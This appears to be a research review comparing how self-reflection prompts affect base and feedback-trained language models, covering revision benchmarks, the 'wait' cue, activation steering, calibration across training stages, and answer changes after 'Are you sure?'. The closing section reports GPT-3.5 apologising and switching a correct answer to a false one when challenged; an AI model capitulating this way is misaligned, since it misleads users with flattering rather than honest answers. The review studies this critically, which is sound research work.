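If α is 0.6, the model rejects its answer 40% of the time at temperature 1, about 31% at 0.5 and never at zero. These random rejections would turn right answers into wrong ones. They should matter less if the model gives its reasons before its verdict, because the reasons nearly settle the verdict and α is then close to 0 or 1. This fits the researchers' results on CommonSenseQA. GPT-3.5, which usually gave its verdict first, revised worse as the temperature rose, while GPT-4-Turbo, which gave its reasons first, was hardly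 affected.

Temperature cannot explain all the failures, though. Huang and colleagues ran GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 at temperature zero, and Llama-2 still lost more than 25 points on both benchmarks. In *Self-Reflection Makes Large Language Models Safer, Less Biased, and Ideologically Neutral*, Liu, AlDahoul and colleagues (2024) tried up to nine reflection prompts on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and found similar results at temperatures 0 and 1.

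Their largest gain came from Gemini on GSM8K. Gemini scored 37.3% when the first prompt did not ask for working, and 88.1% after it was asked to evaluate its answer critically. But it scored 93.1% without reflection when the first prompt asked it to think step by step, so the second pass had mostly given it a chance to write out the calculation. GPT-4o-mini and Llama wrote out their steps without being told to and did not gain in this way. A base model that gives a bare first answer could show the same large improvement, which would raise D even if the model never found a mistake.

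Some of the largest losses in this study look like scoring errors. One prompt asked the model to assign probabilities to its answer being right or wrong before repeating its final answer. Gemini's accuracy fell from 93.1% to 2.5% on GSM8K, where answers are numbers, but only from 79.8% to 76.9% on the multiple-choice MMLU test. Another prompt gave the model two numbered options, to change its answer or keep it. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 92.0% to 50.5% on GSM8K but by only 1.5 points on MMLU. The scoring program may have read a probability or an option number as the model's answer.

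Reflection worked better when the model had to judge whether its output was offensive. The researchers collected 927 French sentences that all three models had translated, including 445 offensive ones that the models ideally would have refused. On reflection, GPT-4o-mini withdrew 75.8% of the offensive translations and kept 97.8% of the harmless ones. When it screened the French text without reflecting on a translation, it caught about as many offensive sentences but kept only 82.9% of the harmless ones. An assistant may therefore be able to judge tone by rereading its output even if it cannot judge a chain of reasoning. But Gemini and Llama did considerably worse on this task.

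### Tasks with answers that are easy to check

Stav and colleagues argue that how much revision helps depends on what the second pass can do in a given task. They tested five newer models at temperature zero. The reasoning tests were 234 SAT problems, about 900 questions from BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), and 200 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The table gives accuracy before and after revision.

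| Test | Mistral Large | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini Pro |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SAT | 34.6 → 65.0 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 60.7 → 82.9 | 97.0 → 100 |
| BBEH, open-ended | 17.0 → 25.7 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 80.9 → 82.3 |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 27.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 84.0 → 85.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.5 → 12.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 | 13.5 → 20.0 | 16.5 → 23.5 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

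"Gemini Pro" is Gemini 3 Pro in the first three rows and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the last, because Google withdrew the earlier version during the study. Accuracy rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons, but on Humanity's Last Exam only DeepSeek's and Flash Lite's gains were statistically significant.

SAT gave the largest and most consistent improvement. Finding a solution can take a long search, but checking one only requires checking each condition in the formula, such as "x1 is true or x2 is false". Revision removed about 66% of the errors on average and seldom changed right answers to wrong ones. Mistral made such changes most often, to about 6% of its right answers.

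To see whether checkability mattered within BBEH, the researchers had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate its 23 tasks on how easy their answers are to verify and how much reasoning they need. Average gains rose with both ratings. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.65 for checkability and 0.54 for reasoning. Revision raised scores by 13.4 points on puzzles about who is lying and lowered them by 4.3 points on film recommendations, which had low ratings for both. Exceptions included logic-grid puzzles, which gained the most (16.2 points) with a checkability rating of only 36 out of 100, and a task about geometric shapes, which lost 2.1 points despite needing a lot of reasoning.

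Initial accuracy barely correlated with the gains across these tasks (0.05), so low starting scores do not explain the pattern. However, the correlation between gains and checkability varied widely between models, from 0.68 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.13 for Gemini Pro.

Differences between the first and second prompts may have contributed to the gains. On SAT, only the second prompt included a clause-by-clause checking procedure. On the open-ended BBEH questions, the first prompt described the model as a "precise short-answer engine", while the revision prompt called for reasoning as well as an answer. Some models may have improved because they wrote out their reasoning for the first time, as Gemini 1.5 Flash did on GSM8K. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with majority voting or with a second attempt without critique.

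Gemini Pro's small gains seem to fit the hypothesis that some models already reflect. Stav and colleagues suggest that a second pass may add less when a model "implicitly self-corrects during reasoning". The recovery rates on the open-ended BBEH questions appear to support this. Gemini Pro corrected its answers to 1.8% of all questions and left 17.3% wrong, so it recovered about 9% of its errors (1.8 / 19.1). Mistral corrected 12.7% and left 70.2% wrong, so it recovered about 15% (12.7 / 82.9).

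The lower rate has at least three possible explanations. Gemini may have checked its work before giving its first answer and already fixed the mistakes it could find. Or it may have solved the easier questions on the first attempt without checking, so that only the hardest remained. In either case, the remaining errors would be hard to correct on a second look. The lower rate could also be due to chance, because Gemini made only about 95 errors on this test and corrected about nine.

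The other tests show the opposite order.

| Test | Gemini Pro, recovery | Mistral, recovery | Gemini Pro, harm | Mistral, harm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SAT | 100% | 50% | 0% | 6% |
| BBEH, open-ended | 9% | 15% | 0.5% | 24% |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 25% | 12% | 3% | 35% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 16% | 10% | 27% | 63% |

Gemini Pro recovered a larger share of its errors on three of the four tests and had a lower harm rate on all four. It corrected all seven of its errors on SAT, where checking is easiest. Its recovery rate should have been low there too if earlier self-checking had already provided most of the benefit of a reflection prompt. Its gains were small mainly because its starting scores were high, except on Humanity's Last Exam, where it also changed more than a quarter of its right answers to wrong ones.

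### The missing base models

Nearly all of these experiments used assistants that had gone through several stages of training. They estimate the effect of reflection prompts on feedback-trained models, which ranges from large losses on CommonSenseQA to a 30-point gain on SAT, but they provide no matching estimate for base models. They also cannot show how much of that effect is due to preference training, because newer assistants such as Gemini Pro have had reinforcement learning on reasoning as well.

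*On the Intrinsic Self-Correction Capability of LLMs* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2024) is a partial exception. Its text-only tasks used zephyr-7b-sft-full, a version of Mistral-7B with SFT but no preference training. Repeated instructions such as "Please do not be biased or rely on stereotypes" reduced biased answers and toxic language. On the bias task, the model reached its best score after one round. A reflection prompt can therefore work on such tasks without preference training. The researchers left out reasoning tasks because it is disputed whether self-correction helps with them. They also did not run the text tasks on the original Mistral-7B or on a preference-trained version of Zephyr.

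## Reflection in base models

A self-reflection prompt can improve a base model's reasoning only if the model can sometimes find and correct its mistakes. Evidence of this ability is easy to misread, because a model can write "wait" without checking anything, or check its steps without getting more answers right.

### Getting a base model to answer

A base model may respond to a question by writing more questions, so researchers put a few solved examples before the question or place it in a template, such as a short introduction to a conversation in which an assistant solves a user's problem.

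Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave six base models 500 competition problems and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each response answered the question or just continued the text. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often with a conversation template than without one. When given only the question, DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often, while the Qwen2.5 models answered every time. The pretraining data for Qwen2.5-Math included question-and-answer pairs of the kind used to train chat models, so Liu and colleagues suspect that these base models already behave much like models that have had supervised fine-tuning.

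Prompt format can affect a base model's score more than reflection is likely to. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 69.0% of the MATH-500 competition problems when given only the question and 61.6% when the question followed four solved examples. It solved none when the question was put in the conversation template.

The cue "Wait," avoids part of this difficulty, because it is not a request.

### Correcting planted mistakes

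Essential AI tried this cue on 40 checkpoints of Olmo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. The checkpoints had 7, 13 or 32 billion parameters and had been trained on between 38 billion and about 6 trillion tokens. All came from the main pretraining run, before any mid-training.

Most of the test questions came with a deliberately wrong solution. For GSM8K-Platinum, a cleaned-up version of the GSM8K arithmetic problems, the researchers had DeepSeek-V3 turn each correct solution into a short program, alter the program, and translate the result back into words. Each alteration changed a number or an operation, or added or removed a step. After discarding cases where the final answer stayed the same, the researchers had 8,223 wrong solutions to 1,209 questions. Each checkpoint received a question, a wrong solution and the word "Wait,".

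In one of these questions, a man buys a $400 radiator at 80% off and pays a mechanic $50 an hour for three hours. The planted solution had the correct amounts for the radiator ($80) and the labour ($150), but gave $80 as the total. After "Wait,", a 7-billion-parameter checkpoint less than a tenth of the way through pretraining wrote "I forgot to include the cost of the mechanic" and reached the right total, $230.

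Accuracy on planted mistakes rose with the logarithm of pretraining compute. The correlation was 0.84 on GSM8K-Platinum and averaged 0.76 across six datasets, which also covered code, logic and trivia. The share of responses that explicitly acknowledged a mistake rose too.

To find out what the cue contributed, the researchers compared it with no cue and with "Wait, I made a mistake". Even without a cue, the checkpoints recovered from some planted mistakes, and more often as pretraining went on. "Wait," raised accuracy considerably, and announcing the mistake raised it further. The results with "Wait," fitted a weighted average:

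accuracy with "Wait," = e × T + (1 − e) × S.

Here e is the share of responses that explicitly acknowledge a mistake, T is accuracy when the cue states that there is a mistake, and S is accuracy with no cue and no remark about a mistake. Suppose that T is 60% and S is 20%. Accuracy with "Wait," is then 30% if e is 25%, and 40% if e is 50%. On this account, the cue works by leading the model to treat its earlier working as wrong in some responses, and more pretraining makes that reaction more common.

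The cue may be needed because next-token training favours consistency with the preceding text. After a planted wrong solution, the checkpoints generally gave the matching wrong answer a higher probability than the correct one. This gap shrank during pretraining and almost disappeared in some of the largest checkpoints.

However, every planted solution was wrong, so rejecting it was always correct. The test would not penalize a model that rejected everything it read. The experiment therefore measures something like a recovery rate, but not a harm rate.

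Outputs that acknowledged a mistake also did not always correct it sensibly. One planted solution gave 0.0375 as the number of trucks needed for a delivery. A checkpoint's output noted that this was not a whole number, then rounded it to 0.037.

The checkpoints did worse on their own mistakes than on planted ones. They corrected at least one of their own in 154 of the 240 combinations of checkpoint and dataset, and at least one planted mistake in 231. A single success was enough to count, so neither figure measures how often the checkpoints recovered. The researchers also kept only the questions that every checkpoint of a given size had answered wrongly, which left between 50 and 113 questions per size on GSM8K-Platinum. On these, the rate of explicit reflection, meaning admissions of error, had a correlation of 0.75 with the logarithm of pretraining compute, while accuracy had a correlation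 of only 0.32.

### How often base models reflect unprompted

*From Emergence to Control* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found reflection in about 0.6% of Qwen2.5-1.5B's answers to MATH-500. The figure was almost 100% for a model of the same size fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

Even the rare cases may not involve much checking. In the example Zhu and colleagues print, step eight of the model's solution has the heading "Reconsider the relationship between geometric and arithmetic subsequences", but the final answer is 2 instead of the correct 504.

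DeepSeek-V3-Base is a better example. DeepSeek trained it by RLVR, with no SFT or preference training, to produce the reasoning model R1-Zero. DeepSeek reported an "aha moment" during that training, when the model began to reconsider what it had written. Phrases such as "wait" or "alternatively" often mark this behaviour, according to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025). Liu and colleagues found that the base model already produced such passages. On a problem about Pascal's triangle, it wrote the stage direction "awkward silence", then "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again", and then the correct formula for the number of entries in the first n rows. The stage direction suggests that the model learned this behaviour from informal human writing.

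It is hard to say how common such passages are because the count depends on the method. Liu and colleagues used a prompt template with an instruction to think before answering, and they counted a question if at least one of eight responses contained reflection. They left "wait" off their keyword list because it produced too many false matches. "Check again" was also misleading in one solution, where it referred to the next round of a systematic search. They therefore required the keyword match and GPT-4o-mini's judgement to agree.

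Using a language model alone to identify reflection can give badly wrong results. Kou and colleagues had experts label 60 sentences from Olmo 3's base model and from its RL-Zero descendant, then weighted the results to estimate how often each model revises something. The estimated rate was 1.3% of sentences for the base model and 15.9% after RLVR. With one automated judge, the rates were 26.0% and 12.9%, a fall instead of a rise. A second automated judge was much closer to the experts.

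Zhu and colleagues also tested whether a suitable context would bring out more reflection. They gave Qwen2.5-1.5B the reasoning model's working up to the point where that model wrote "wait", and the base model reflected in 18.6% of cases when continuing it. This shows that the base model can produce reflection in the right setting, but not that it noticed a mistake. The inserted text was already in a reasoning model's style, and such models often write "wait" after correct steps. In one example from the paper, the reasoning model finds the correct angle and then rechecks it repeatedly.

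### From more reflection to better answers

Zhu and colleagues went on to change the model's internal activations, the numbers that a network computes at each layer as it processes text. They recorded activations at the token just before a "wait", and at identical tokens that did not lead to reflection. The two groups formed separate clusters in both the base model and the reasoning model. Subtracting one group's average from the other's gives a direction, v, associated with reflection. The researchers then replaced the activation h at a chosen layer with

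h + αv⟨h, v⟩,

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the dot product of the two vectors and α sets the strength of the change. This technique, called steering, requires no further training. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500, averaged over five runs.

| Model | No cue | "Wait" added | Steered towards reflection |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.5% | 29.6% | 36.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8% | 46.0% | 56.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 84.1% | 85.5% | 87.4% |
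| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 92.7% | 93.1% | 93.5% |

The first two rows are the closest evidence here of how a reflection prompt affects a base model's own answers. Adding "wait" raised scores by 1 or 2 points, which is within the variation between runs, and made the responses about three times as long. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a feedback-trained model from another family, lost about 4 points with the same cue.

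Steering raised the two base models' scores by 9 and 12 points, so they seem to have some ability that the word "wait" doesn't bring out. That ability may not be error correction. Steering also lengthened the responses, and the comparison has no control that steers in an unrelated direction. Formatting may also have contributed to the gains. On GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option science questions, the base models scored 5.7% and 16.2% without steering, below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that many of their answers were unreadable. Steering slightly lowered the larger model's score on that test.

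A model that reflects often may still gain little from it. Liu and colleagues took questions on which R1-Zero sometimes reflected, sampled 100 responses to each, and compared the responses with and without reflection. For nearly half of the questions, the reflective responses were no more accurate. R1-Zero is a reasoning model, not a base model, and the comparison may understate the benefit of reflection, because a model could be more likely to reflect when an attempt is going badly.

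### Why some base models reflect more than others

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen2.5-3B with Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Before any further training, Qwen checked its results and abandoned failing approaches much more often than Llama did. Yet both models started with similarly low scores, so these behaviors had not yet improved Qwen's performance much.

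RLVR raised Qwen to about 60% but Llama to only about 30%. To test whether the habit was responsible, the researchers "primed" Llama by fine-tuning it on Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to include checking and backtracking. After the same RLVR, the primed Llama matched Qwen. Wrong solutions worked as well as right ones if they contained the same behaviours, but priming with placeholder text of equal length left Llama at about 30% to 35%. Priming is a form of SFT, so the experiment does not show that a reflection prompt would have helped the original Llama.

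The habit can also come from pretraining text. Gandhi and colleagues found that checking and backtracking were rare even in the 200,000 documents they examined from two collections of mathematical web text. They then continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text selected for these behaviours, a tiny amount by pretraining standards. After RLVR, this model performed about as well as Qwen. A control model, pretrained on text in the same format but with little checking or backtracking, improved much less. A small part of the training text can therefore make one base model reflect more readily than another, before either has had any human feedback.

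### Where "wait" comes from

Kou and colleagues traced the word "wait" through the training histories of 120 models. They counted how often it appeared per 1,000 generated tokens, mostly on MATH-500, and considered it nearly absent when the rate was below 0.05.

Eighteen RLVR runs started from base models that almost never wrote "wait", had no SFT stage, and met the study's quality checks. The nine base models came from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral families. RLVR raised accuracy by a median of 42.9 points, but "wait" remained nearly absent in 17 of the 18 runs. For example, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B's accuracy rose from 10.8% to 91.4%, and it wrote "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens. Some of that gain probably came from format, since its base model scored poorly under the template used.

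The exception was General-Reasoner, trained from Qwen3-4B-Base, which used "wait" 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens and used it for real corrections, such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here." Kou and colleagues suspect that the base model had already learned the word but rarely used it, because Qwen3's developers increased the share of reasoning and synthetic data late in pretraining.

By contrast, 13 of 14 models whose base version did not use "wait" adopted the word after fine-tuning on other models' written reasoning. The median rate was 3.54 per 1,000 tokens. The remaining model, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, began sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead.

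The Olmo 3 checkpoints show when the word arrives within a single family. These are the rates for the 7-billion-parameter version:

| Checkpoint | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---:|
| End of main pretraining | 0.04 |
| After mid-training | 4.03 |
| Finished base model | 4.94 |
| Think model after SFT | 4.8 |
| Think model after DPO | 3.9 |
| Think model after RLVR | 4.5 |

The rate rose about a hundredfold during mid-training, when the developers added reasoning traces. The later training stages of Think, Olmo 3's reasoning model, changed it little. In the 32-billion-parameter version, RLVR moved it from 4.5 to 4.2. The Think rows use a different prompt and sampling temperature from the base rows, so small differences between the two groups mean little. The timing links the increase to mid-training but doesn't show which documents caused it. Preference training clearly did not introduce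 the word, since the base model already wrote it about as often as the Think model.

In the finished base model, the word carries some information about errors. Kou and colleagues gave the model the beginnings of solutions, some correct and some with one arithmetic error, and checked whether "wait" appeared within two sentences. It followed 47.1% of the openings with an error and 19.9% of the correct ones. A standard measure of how well a signal separates two cases is

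d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, and zero means no separation. Here d′ is about 0.77, so the word is a real but weak sign of an error. RLVR applied directly to this base raised d′ to 1.29, while also making "wait" more common after correct steps.

In a further test, closer to a reflection prompt, Kou and colleagues inserted either "Wait," or the neutral "Next," after a correct step. According to an automated judge, the base model then revised the step in 11.7% of cases after "Wait," and 5.0% after "Next,". The judge agreed poorly with human labels, and the researchers consider the result inconclusive as evidence that "Wait," encourages unnecessary revision. The test does not supply the harm rate missing from the Olmo 2 experiments.

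A model can also check its work without writing "wait". The Qwen2.5 base models almost never write it, yet Qwen2.5-3B checked and backtracked on Countdown. Later in its RLVR training, that model stopped writing that an attempt was too high and just tried the next combination. Reasoning can improve even if a model stops using the word. Kou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 solutions containing sentences that began with "Wait,", which raised the word's rate to 7.52 per 1,000 tokens. After RLVR, the word did not appear in a sample of about 3 million tokens, and accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%.

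### Recent base models are not a clean control

Olmo 3 is not unusual among recent models. MiMo-7B-Base writes "wait" 4.95 times per 1,000 tokens, and SmolLM3-3B-Base writes it 4.18 times. Both had reasoning data in their pretraining mixtures. The four Qwen3.5 base models that Kou and colleagues tested write it between 0.93 and 1.96 times per 1,000 tokens.

A recent base model can therefore acquire habits of reflection second-hand, from the kinds of training it is supposed to lack.

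This contamination could make a test of the hypothesis misleading, in a direction that is hard to predict. If a recent base model and its feedback-trained descendant both already reflect because of reasoning traces in mid-training, a reflection prompt might help them equally little, so that D is zero. That result would fit the idea behind the hypothesis, that a prompt adds little to an existing habit, even though it would seem to count against the hypothesis itself. The traces might instead make the base model better at using the prompt, which would push D upwards.

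A base model that rarely writes "wait" may still have been pretrained on data like that used in fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-Math hardly ever writes the word, but its pretraining included question-and-answer data, which could help it respond to a reflection prompt as a model with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) would. Inspecting the training data is a better check, but it is possible only for models whose data is public, such as Olmo.

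Olmo 3's checkpoint from the end of main pretraining was trained on far fewer reasoning traces than the finished base, but it solved only 0.1% of MATH-500 with Kou and colleagues' prompt, so testing it would require easier questions and a few solved examples. Olmo 2 may be a better choice, since its finished 7-billion-parameter base writes "wait" only 0.16 times per 1,000 tokens, and its earlier checkpoints could already correct some planted mistakes. Repeating the planted-mistake experiment with correct solutions mixed in would show how often "Wait," leads a base model to abandon a right answer.

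## How human feedback changes the response to a reflection prompt

Preference training could change what a reflection prompt does in three ways. It could make a model better at following the request to check its answer. It could change how well the model tells its right answers from its wrong ones. And it could make the model more likely to change an answer just because the prompt suggests it is wrong.

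These effects would move D, the base model's gain minus the feedback-trained model's gain, in different directions. If feedback-trained models are better at following instructions, they would make better use of the prompt, which would lower D. If they are worse at detecting errors or more likely to give in, D would rise. In that case, a positive D would result from human feedback making revision less reliable, not from feedback-trained models already checking their work.

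### Following a request to avoid bias

In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2023), Ganguli, Askell and colleagues varied the amount of RLHF directly. They tested Anthropic models of eight sizes, from 810 million to 175 billion parameters, each after 50 steps of RLHF and then at every hundredth step from 100 to 1,000.

The main test was BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. In one question, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a cab on Uber, and the model has to say which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The text doesn't say, so the right answer is "Can't be determined." A bias score of 0 means no bias, and a score of 1 means every answer naming a person fits the stereotype.

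The researchers compared three prompts. The first contained only the question. The second added "Please ensure that your answer is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes." For the third, they also started the model's reply with a sentence about how to avoid bias, let the model write up to 256 tokens of reasoning, and then asked for an answer.

With the question alone, bias scores stayed near 0 in small models and reached about 0.20 in large ones. At 175 billion parameters and 800 steps of RLHF, adding the instruction cut the score by about 43%, and adding the instruction with reasoning cut it by about 84%. More RLHF lowered the 175-billion-parameter model's bias under all three prompts, and the drop was largest with the instruction alone. The instruction's benefit therefore grew with RLHF, contrary to the hypothesis that self-reflection prompts help base models more.

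In a second test, models read a law professor's description of a student and decided whether to admit the student to a class. Only the student's race varied, and the test measured how much this changed the probability of a "yes". After 50 steps of RLHF, the largest model was about 15 points less likely to admit Black students than white ones, even with an instruction to be fair. Adding reasoning reduced the gap to about 5 points. With the instruction alone, the gap closed at about 600 steps of RLHF, and by 1,000 steps the model favoured Black students by about 10 points. With reasoning, the gap closed at about 200 steps and then also reversed.

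Ganguli and colleagues note that some people may consider this reversal desirable. The instruction asked for equal treatment, though, so the reversal is an over-correction. RLHF made the model react more strongly to the instruction, and beyond a certain point this moved the result further from equal treatment.

RLHF had no clear effect on the third test, Winogender, which measures whether a model's choice of pronoun for an occupation, such as "nurse", follows the share of women in that job. Without an instruction, the correlation was about 0.6. After only 50 steps of RLHF, an instruction with reasoning brought it close to 0 in the largest model, and an instruction to match the employment statistics brought it close to 1. Further RLHF made no consistent difference. The researchers suggest that choosing a pronoun is easy enough for a small amount of RLHF to suffice.

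Two of the three tests therefore count against the hypothesis, but only indirectly. They measure bias rather than reasoning, and the instruction comes before the answer, so the model has no earlier answer to revise. The instruction also names the kind of mistake to avoid ("Don't rely on stereotypes"), which makes it much more specific than "Check your work."

The comparison also has no model without RLHF. Its least-trained model had 50 steps of RLHF and might have learned to follow such requests during them. Ganguli and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a more tailored prompt reduced BBQ bias in code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model without RLHF. The SFT-only version of Zephyr also gave less biased answers when told to avoid stereotypes. A model can therefore respond to such a prompt without RLHF, though RLHF may strengthen the response.

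### Better answers without recognising the problem

Ganguli and colleagues concluded that moral self-correction appears at about 22 billion parameters. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction*, put the threshold at 3.8 billion. They tested seven models on Winogender and parts of BBQ. Instructions to avoid bias helped the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3 and three larger Llama-2 models but made OLMo-1B worse. Two versions of GPT-2 could not produce answers in the required format.

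The researchers credit Phi-3's safety training, because the model did better on BBQ than even the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2. This fits the idea that feedback makes reflection prompts more useful. However, the three models that failed were the only ones known to be base models and also the smallest, and Phi-3 differs from Llama-2 in its pretraining as well as its safety training. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of feedback from the effects of size and pretraining.

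Liu, Xue and colleagues also reversed the instruction and asked for biased answers. The 7- and 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 models became more biased on every task. Their improvement under the original instruction may therefore have come from compliance rather than any judgement that stereotypes are wrong.

*Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) tested more directly whether models recognise what they are correcting. On BBQ questions about age, Mistral-7B gave the unbiased answer 58.6% of the time at first, 87.0% after repeated instructions to avoid bias, and 99.3% when it also wrote out its reasoning. But when asked to name the stereotyped group in each question, the model did worse on four of the six kinds of bias examined if its prompt included the self-correction dialogue.

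In a similar test on toxic language, the model had to pick the less toxic of two responses from its own series of revisions. It picked correctly less often than its revisions had reduced toxicity. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because two responses drawn at random from one series may be almost equally toxic and therefore hard to choose between. The BBQ result is stronger evidence that a model can improve its answers without identifying the problem. On BBQ, the model only has to learn that a request to avoid bias usually calls for "Can't be determined."

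On an arithmetic problem, "Check your work" doesn't indicate what the right answer looks like. The model can benefit from the prompt only if it has some internal sign that its answer is wrong.

### Confidence as a clue to errors

A low probability for its own answer is one possible sign that a model should reconsider it. This sign is useful if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match its accuracy, so answers with a probability of 70% are right about 70% of the time. If the model gives 95% to right and wrong answers alike, the probabilities don't show which ones to reconsider.

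Pretraining tends to produce good calibration because of its penalty, −log p. Suppose that an answer is right in a fraction q of similar cases and the model gives it probability p. The average penalty is

−q × ln p − (1 − q) × ln(1 − p),

which is lowest when p equals q. If q is 0.7, the penalty is 0.61 at p = 0.7 but 0.93 at p = 0.95, so exaggerated confidence is costly. SFT uses the same penalty on different text.

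DPO works differently. For a pair of answers, its loss is

−ln σ(β × Δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x).

Here Δ measures how much training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and β is a positive constant. For any one pair, the loss keeps falling however large Δ gets, but it falls more and more slowly.

Early studies of large models reported that post-training harms calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites Kadavath and colleagues (2022) and OpenAI's GPT-4 report among them. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) also cites the GPT-4 report for the finding that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration even when accuracy improves.

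Later work tried to find which training stage causes miscalibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared the Mistral-7B base model with a version trained with SFT and a version trained with SFT and DPO. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. *BaseCal* (2026), however, attributes overconfidence to instruction tuning as well as RLHF.

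*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) gives some evidence that the training method affects calibration even without human preferences. The paper compares SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, each used to train Qwen3-4B on identical data. SFT produced good calibration, and the other two methods made it worse. The DPO data contained no human preferences, since it paired correct labels with randomly chosen wrong ones or with empty answers. However, the starting model was already instruction-tuned, so the experiment compares methods of further training rather than a base model with versions trained from it.

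### Confident errors at each stage

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, tracked confident errors through all the stages of training. They asked 22,267 factual questions from PopQA and TriviaQA, and counted an answer as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. Across five pairs of models, the instruction-tuned version made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors as the base version.

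They also tested each stage of Tülu 3, a family of open models built on the Llama-3.1-8B base model. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Base | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| SFT | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| RLVR | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

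Confident errors rose nearly 14-fold, from 63 to 852. Much of this increase came from the final model being confident about four times as often as the base model. The final model's confident answers were right about 87% of the time, compared with 96% for the base model, so confidence became a weaker but still useful sign that an answer was correct.

The table also shows confident errors increasing at each stage of training, not only during preference training. SFT quadrupled the number, DPO more than doubled it again, and RLVR added over a third. Some counts differ between the paper's tables, with 38 confident errors for the Llama-3.1-8B base in one and 63 in another, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its exact size.

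Answer length can also distort this measure. In a second line of models, built on Mistral-7B, confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after SFT and then rose to 655 after DPO. The SFT model answered in full sentences, which lower the average probability because they contain ordinary words with several natural alternatives. Measured by the first token alone, the model became more confident at both stages.

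Huang, Li and colleagues then tested another possible sign of error, disagreement between repeated answers to the same question. Their score is 1 if wrong answers always show more disagreement than right ones and 0.5 if disagreement predicts correctness no better than chance. The score was 0.78 for base models and 0.51 for instruction-tuned ones. In the tuned models, 68.4% of confident errors were stable, meaning the model gave the same false answer when asked again.

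These results favour a positive D, since base models seem to have better information about which of their factual answers are wrong. But they may not be able to use that information when asked to check. Assigning 40% probability to an answer does not make a model write "I may be wrong" and look for a better one. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* also found that base models were calibrated on mathematics when they answered immediately, but miscalibrated, usually underconfident, when they reasoned first. Their advantage may therefore be smaller on worked solutions, where people most often use reflection prompts.

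A reflection prompt also shows the model its own answer, which can itself affect the model's confidence. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it. That should make them less likely to correct their errors.

Models often abandon confident answers when asked to review them. Huang, Li and colleagues asked instruction-tuned models to check whether their previous answer was factually correct. Llama-3-8B-Instruct dropped only 4.9% of its confident errors and kept 81.4% of its correct answers, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct kept just 1.9% of its correct answers. The researchers told the models to reply "I do not know" or give a correction if they found "any factual error or uncertainty", so many of the lost answers may have been abstentions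 rather than new mistakes.

### "Are you sure?"

Asking a model whether it is sure can act as a hint that its answer is wrong. Krishna, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of Iterative Prompting on Truthfulness*, gave GPT-3.5 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and then asked "Are you sure?" Accuracy fell from about 70% to about 45% after one round. In one case, the model correctly answered that Canada is not part of the UK. When asked if it was sure, it apologised for the confusion and chose the option that Canada is part of the UK.

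Every reply to "Are you sure?" began with an apology, even when the first answer was right. When the researchers repeated the original question instead, the share of replies with an apology fell to 44%, and accuracy rose over ten rounds from 69.1% to 74.2%. When they repeated it with a request to gather relevant facts, the apologies disappeared and accuracy rose from 68.7% to 73.7%. The harm therefore came from wording that the model treated as a complaint, not from the second attempt itself.

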